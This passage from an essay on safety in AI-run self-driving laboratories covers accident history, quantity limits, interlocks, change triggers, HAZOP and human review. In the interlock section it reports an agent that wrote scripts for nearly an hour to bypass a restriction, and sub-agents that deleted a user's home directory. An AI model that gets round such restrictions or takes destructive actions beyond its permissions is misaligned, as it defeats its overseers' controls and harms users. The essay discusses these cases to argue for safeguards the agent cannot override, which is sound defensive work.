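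The situation is fairly similar to one in a laboratory, since the Texas Tech students also had a goal, an obstacle and an apparently reasonable way round it. The means available are less similar, because an agent with a web browser has many ways around a restriction, whereas Liu and colleagues' agent could reach its instrument only through services that checked each request. When the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it, the software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted the request for the researcher to consider. That was the right response, but one blocked attempt in one campaign is little evidence of how the agent would behave with more freedom.

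The finding about real surroundings may matter more than it seems, because some software rehearses every command on a digital twin, so the agent spends much of its time in a simulation that resembles the real room. An agent that mistook a real run for a rehearsal might treat a spill as a flaw in the simulation. No such case has been published.

### The public record of automated accidents

There appears to be no public investigation of an accident in an AI-run laboratory, and no public collection of near misses. Technical papers and news stories contain a handful of remarks, most only a sentence or two long, about incidents such as a robot arm breaking a glass door at the Hein Lab, a misidentified by-product in *Safe-SDL*, and the jams and spills that stop the A-Lab at night. None of them describes an injury. People in the field clearly know that things go wrong. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven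 Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biological experiments.

The lack of reported accidents in these laboratories is weak evidence of safety. There are still few of them, and they mostly handle small amounts of well-understood materials. Nobody publishes how many hours they run, so even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate. The owner of a robot that ruins a furnace may also have no duty to report it and some reason not to.

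### What automation removes and adds

The best argument for automation is that it moves people away from the hazard. If a robot had been stirring the powder at Texas Tech, the explosion would have destroyed a gripper instead of injuring a student. Sangji would probably be alive if a machine had filled the syringe behind a shield. Robots can also work with very little material. The reactions in Ginkgo's plates were 20 microlitres each, and an explosion of that volume would be much less serious than one in a 50-litre tank.

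An agent can also read all the relevant documents, which people don't always do. The UCLA postdoc put the manufacturer's bulletin aside, and the Hawaii researchers may never have seen their tank's instructions. An agent would only need to have the document and treat it as binding. Its judgement therefore looks most likely to help prevent accidents caused by broken rules.

Agents lack the senses that gave people their last warnings before accidents. Ekins-Coward felt shocks, heard a crack and smelled burning. Workers at Los Alamos saw foam and coloured smoke. A robot would need a suitable sensor for each of these signs. But in both cases people noticed the warnings and work continued, so better senses would not have been enough.

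Robots also work without colleagues nearby who might mention a hazard in passing. The university technician in Hawaii would have refused to work on the tank if anyone had mentioned hydrogen. But colleagues can also give bad advice. At Texas Tech, a fellow student suggested taking a reaction that was making banging noises out of its ice bath.

People still enter automated laboratories to refill, clean and repair equipment, so they tend to arrive when something has jammed or spilled and the software's record is least reliable. The technician who died at the magnet laboratory in Florida was taking apart a pipe, not running an experiment. Some repairs can't be done remotely. Early on, the A-Lab's team had to rig up a fake finger so that the robots could press a machine's start button, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Somebody has to remember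 every such change.

Speed also changes the risk. Suppose one step has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a fire each time. Someone who does it ten times a week has about a 1% chance of a fire that week. A robot working 100 times as fast, which is roughly what the A-Lab achieves, has a 63% chance. The risk per experiment is the same, and a fire in an empty room is much better than one in front of a student. But a person who makes a mistake has time to think about it before the next attempt, and may mention it to a colleague, while a robot could repeat the mistake a hundred times in the same period.

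## Safeguards that do not depend on a complete list of rules

A robot that can repeat a mistake a hundred times before anyone looks needs protection against mistakes that nobody foresaw. Chemical plants have long had such protection, including relief valves that open when the pressure gets too high, whether the cause is a fire, a blocked pipe or a reaction nobody knew about. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists strategies that don't require estimating how likely each danger is, such as making a design stronger than necessary, making it fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread.

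Different kinds of cause call for different safeguards:

| Kind of cause | Safeguards most likely to help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Human review; hardware that makes the breach difficult | Beijing |
| Rule followed | Quantity limits; hazard analysis | Hawaii |
| Missing rule | Quantity limits; hazard analysis | Texas Tech |
| Tacit knowledge | Hardware that makes the skill unnecessary | UCLA |
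| Improvisation | A trigger that halts work after a change | Minnesota |
| Unnoticed state change | Independent measurement; anomaly detection; relief devices | Dugway |

### Limits on quantity, energy and toxicity

A limit on the quantity of material in a vessel works whatever causes an accident, because it is based on the worst case. Someone works out what the vessel could release if everything in it reacted or escaped at once, then keeps the amount low enough that people nearby would survive.

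In Hawaii, half a litre of the gas mixture at the same pressure would have held energy equivalent to about 0.7 grams of TNT, a hundredth of the energy in the 50-litre tank. But it would have fed the bacteria for only about 43 minutes instead of three days, so there would have been little point in storing it. The researchers would probably have gone back to mixing the gases on their way into the culture.

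Robots make it easier to work with small quantities, and *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues) lists lower use of materials among the benefits of automation. But waste from small experiments accumulates. A robot that runs 1,000 reactions of 0.2 millilitres a day fills a one-litre waste bottle in five days, and the bottle that burst at Texas Tech in 2011 held only waste. The limit on quantity therefore has to cover all the material in one place, including waste.

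Toxic materials need a separate limit, because a harmless amount of one liquid can be a fatal amount of another. Some risk forms can hide this difference by adding scores together. Kennesaw State University's *Risk Assessment for Laboratory Procedures* (2021) gives up to 5 points for the hazard, 5 for using more than two litres and none for ventilation if the work is in a fume hood. A total below 15 calls only for routine precautions. A small vial of dimethylmercury in a hood would get the maximum for hazard but few points for quantity and none for ventilation, so it could easily be rated low risk. The assessor may raise the score, but would have to know the danger already.

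Quantity limits also do little to contain living organisms, since a few surviving spores can multiply.

### Hardware the agent cannot override

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, a switch can cut power to a robot arm whenever someone opens its cage. A heater can have a separate cut-out that disconnects it at 120°C, even if the agent has set it to 300°C.

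Software developers have learned why an agent should not be able to change or bypass such limits. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another described thousands of sub-agents that forgot their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The paper recommends enforcing high-risk limits below the level of the prompt. These are anecdotes about software, but a laboratory could create the same weakness by letting the agent change the heater's cut-out temperature over the network.

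Hardware adds the most protection when it fails independently of the software. Suppose a software guard misses one dangerous command in 10 and a hardware cut-out fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail on one dangerous command in 1,000. If both also rely on one thermometer that sticks one time in 200, they fail together on about six in 1,000.

The device also has to suit the danger. A relief valve can handle pressure that builds up gradually, but a gas explosion is usually too fast for it. Someone has to check that the device is still there, because at Texas A&M brass plugs had replaced the tank's pressure-relief devices.

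An emergency stop needs testing too. In Liu and colleagues' system, it blocks new requests and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop. Nobody used it during the campaign, and the group has not tested whether an undesirable condition would pause the work for human review. Laboratories also need to rehearse for fire, because fire detectors in self-driving laboratories generally don't control the mobile robots, so a robot could keep working during a fire until somebody shut it down.

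### A trigger for changes

Management of change relies on people to recognise a change. Software can instead compare every plan with the record of earlier runs.

The comparison needs a tested range, meaning the conditions under which the laboratory has already run the procedure and checked the outcome. For a quantity such as temperature, the range runs from the lowest tested value to the highest. For solvents, catalysts and vessels, it is a list of those already used. If any part of a plan falls outside the range, work stops until someone has reviewed the plan.

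In this illustration, a laboratory has tested three runs, and the heat a reaction produces doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature. The values in the heat column are multiples of the heat produced by one millilitre at 40°C.

| | Volume | Temperature | Solvent | Heat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested run | 5 mL | 40°C | A | 5 | |
| Tested run | 20 mL | 40°C | A | 20 | |
| Tested run | 5 mL | 60°C | A | 20 | |
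| New plan | 25 mL | 40°C | A | 25 | Halt |
| New plan | 10 mL | 50°C | B | Unknown | Halt |
| New plan | 20 mL | 60°C | A | 80 | Pass |

The last plan passes because the laboratory has tested both 20 millilitres and 60°C, though never together. It would produce four times as much heat as any tested run, while the 25-millilitre plan that the trigger halted would produce only slightly more. Adding heat to the list, with a tested maximum of 20, would fix this example, but only someone who knows that heat matters would think to add it.

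Researchers will want some leeway, perhaps 10% above the highest tested amount. If each successful run automatically extends the range, 25 runs are enough to reach ten times the original amount, so the range should be extended only through a review.

There is little direct evidence on how well such a trigger works. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a related precaution for Google's laboratory agents, which must recheck the state of the equipment and samples before changing a plan. In hindsight, a trigger would have halted the work at Minnesota when the group changed the solvent and at T2 when it enlarged the batch. It would not have halted T2's last batch, because the cooling changed while the plan stayed the same.

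### Hazard analysis before the work starts

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people from several disciplines work through possible deviations from a plan. A consultant recommended one to T2. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the method spread through the chemical industry after an explosion at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974.

The team uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than" as prompts. Suppose a robot has to add 5 millilitres of a liquid to a vessel over ten minutes.

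| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The supply bottle is empty | A later step heats a nearly dry vessel | Weigh the vessel |
| More | The pump doesn't stop | The mixture overheats or forms an unwanted product | Use a supply bottle that holds only 6 mL |
| Less | A partly blocked tube delivers 2 mL | Unreacted material remains and reacts later | Weigh the vessel |
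| Other than | Someone loaded the wrong bottle | An unplanned reaction | Scan the bottle and test a small sample |
| As well as | The vessel contains residue from the last run | A reaction with the residue | Clean and inspect the vessel |
| Faster | All the liquid goes in at once | Heat builds up faster than it can escape | Use a narrow tube that limits the flow |

At Bristol, the guide word "more" would have raised the question of what happens if the yellow colour never disappears. But guide words can't make up for chemistry that nobody on the team knows. At Los Alamos, "other than" might have led someone to ask about a different absorbent, but someone would still have needed to know that wheat reacts with nitrates.

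The method is also designed for a process that does not change. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) notes that periodic paper-based studies struggle to keep up with risks that change during operation. Robots make this worse because, as *ARGOS* (2026) points out, existing automated methods start from a fixed list of robot functions, while users can give open-ended instructions. A laboratory could repeat the analysis whenever the change trigger halts the work, but this would be practical only if the analysis were quick.

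Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, used language models to produce about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If an expert spends three minutes checking each row, the review takes ten hours. Liang and Sin had few industrial studies to compare their results with, so they relied on expert opinion.

Language models have had trouble writing valid hazard scenarios. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one by experts. The models' text scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most, about 34 per worksheet, of which about 21 would be invalid even at the 37% rate. The models also mostly suggested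 procedural safeguards, such as instructions for operators, so a laboratory that accepted their suggestions would end up with more rules and few of the physical protections it needed.

Lee and colleagues used older models, including GPT-4o, but newer ones still have trouble judging risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly but classified the risks badly. The best score was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common risk classes equally. Common errors were leaving out crucial context and misjudging controllability, meaning whether the people involved could still avoid harm. Laboratory work requires a similar judgement about whether anyone could stop a reaction in time.

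Missing context can make an assessment useless. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)*, when staff asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of work with hydrochloric acid, it based its answer on a secondary school setting. The staff were partly responsible because they had given no other context, but a busy researcher might do the same. Models can also learn from past incidents. One example is *HARNESS*, a hazard-forecasting system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025). Such a system can learn only from what people report, and most near misses go unreported.

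In a June 2026 preprint, Kang and colleagues described El Agente Seguro, an agent designed for chemical safety. Liu and colleagues, whose project included several of the same researchers, suggest that it could assess the hazards before a researcher approves a campaign's limits, but they have not yet tested this use. That is a sensible stage for it, because a false warning then takes some time to read but doesn't interrupt a reaction.

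### Independent measurements

Weighing the vessel is often the simplest independent check on a robot. If the software has recorded 5 grams of added liquid but the vessel is only 2 grams heavier, something is wrong, whatever the cause. Weighing would have revealed the excess liquid at Bristol, though it can't identify what is in a flask.

A second sensor can check the first. Suppose two thermometers each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Their readings should almost always agree to within about 2.1°C, which is three standard deviations of the difference between them. A larger gap means at least one is probably wrong, although it may take a third thermometer to find out which. But identical thermometers in the same spot can fail in the same way and still agree.

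Independent measurements could help rule-based guards catch many more dangers. In the LabGuard illustration, the guard caught 41% of dangers when its record was right 70% of the time. If a second measurement exposed 90% of the wrong records, the record would be right 97% of the time and the guard would catch about 57%.

Liu and colleagues describe such checks. In the weakest reactions, the signal had the expected mass, but its isotope pattern didn't fit the product. This revealed an impurity, so the agent reported those yields as upper limits. The researchers also made a pure sample of the product to confirm its identity, and recalculated the main results with the manufacturer's software. The by-product in *Safe-SDL* went undetected because there was no second measurement like these.

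A control, or comparison sample, can serve the same purpose. 张 reports that the AI system in Google's project identified a molecule as better at recognising myoglobin, a muscle protein, but controls showed that the molecule didn't really recognise it.

Indirect measurements also need regular checks. Canty and colleagues warn that a digital twin gradually stops matching the real system, and that a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a difficult one, needs continual updating when a laboratory explores new materials. A wrong reading is also most likely to matter when the materials are new.

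### Anomaly detection and a duty to stop

Anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour, such as a pump drawing more current than usual. It works without a rule for each fault but needs a threshold, and a sensitive threshold causes false alarms.

The time spent checking alarms is easy to underestimate because real problems are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot performs 1,000 steps a day, one of which has a real problem, and that a person takes 15 minutes to check each alarm.

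| False alarms per normal step | Problems detected | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 8% | 2.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1 | 38% | 24 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30% | 0.1 | 75% | 6 minutes |

The first setting finds the most problems, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, so people will probably start to dismiss them. If every stop costs $200 in staff time and idle equipment, that setting costs about $2,400 for each real problem it finds. The threshold should depend on the hazard, because $2,400 is too much for work with food colouring but very little for work with hydrogen, given the injury and damage in Hawaii.

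Some useful checks need only simple arithmetic. If Dugway's failure rate had been 3%, as its officials believed, four or more failures in 20 tests would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. At the actual rate of 21%, that many failures would happen about 63% of the time. A laboratory that stopped whenever it saw four failures in 20 tests would probably have found the problem within a few dozen tests.

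An alarm also has to lead to action. After any unexplained event, work should stop on everything that uses the same material, apparatus or procedure. In Hawaii, that would have included the large tank as well as the small vessel. Someone other than the person who wants the result should decide when to restart.

The software that controls the instruments should enforce a stop when readings are abnormal. The agent shouldn't make that decision, because an agent whose goal is to finish the experiment may accept a weak explanation for the readings. Slow drift is harder to detect because a detector that keeps updating its baseline may come to classify a gradually failing pump as normal.

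### Human review and its costs

Most current systems still rely on people, who can supply facts that no software has recorded. Google calls its system a research prototype, and 张 reports that scientists still review its designs, check its plans and supervise the robot. Turner reports that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA had enough human oversight.

Reviewing every tool call is impractical. At one minute per call, a person would have needed nearly eight hours to review the campaign by Liu and colleagues. In their system, the agent instead drafts the limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher checks and approves them once per campaign. This saves a great deal of time, but a mistake in that review affects every measurement that follows.

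When approvals are frequent, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests will find it hard to read the next one carefully. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who handles 100 a day will see a dangerous one about every ten working days. A laboratory could measure how well reviewers catch errors by secretly adding harmless test requests with known errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

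Watching a machine is even harder than reviewing its plans. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. She also observed that operators who only monitor lose their skills but still have to take over in the most difficult situations.

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with other autonomous technologies, including cars, and calls for more attention to safety as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. Experience with self-driving cars shows that human monitoring can fail. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety operator at the wheel had been looking at a phone shortly before the crash.

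Regular manual work would help laboratory staff keep their skills, but it would also expose them to some hazards and reduce output somewhat. Delley and colleagues instead have scientists diagnose anomalies and record corrections in the system's training archive, which preserves know-how that might otherwise stay unwritten. But scientists must have that know-how before they can record it, and if new researchers only ever supervise robots, few people may eventually be able to make good corrections.

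### The case for rules

All these safeguards contain rules. A quantity limit sets a maximum amount, an interlock has a set point, and a duty to stop has to specify who can restart the work. Hazard analysis also often produces a rule. For example, Stevens Institute of Technology's *Laboratory Risk Assessment* (2026) requires a new standard operating procedure for any hazard that the institute's chemical hygiene plan doesn't control.

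Rules also have practical advantages over judgement. A computer can check thousands of actions against them with very little computation and give the same answer each time. Rules are also easy to audit. The log kept by Liu and colleagues shows which check blocked each request and why, whereas a language model's explanation of its own decision may not give the real reason. When the same accident keeps happening, a specific rule is probably the easiest way to prevent it.

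A list of rules is weak if it needs a separate rule for every danger. A few broad rules avoid much of this problem: limit the contents of each vessel, halt outside the tested range, and stop after an unexplained event. None of them is specific to a chemical, so a laboratory could have written them before anyone at Texas Tech made the powder that exploded.
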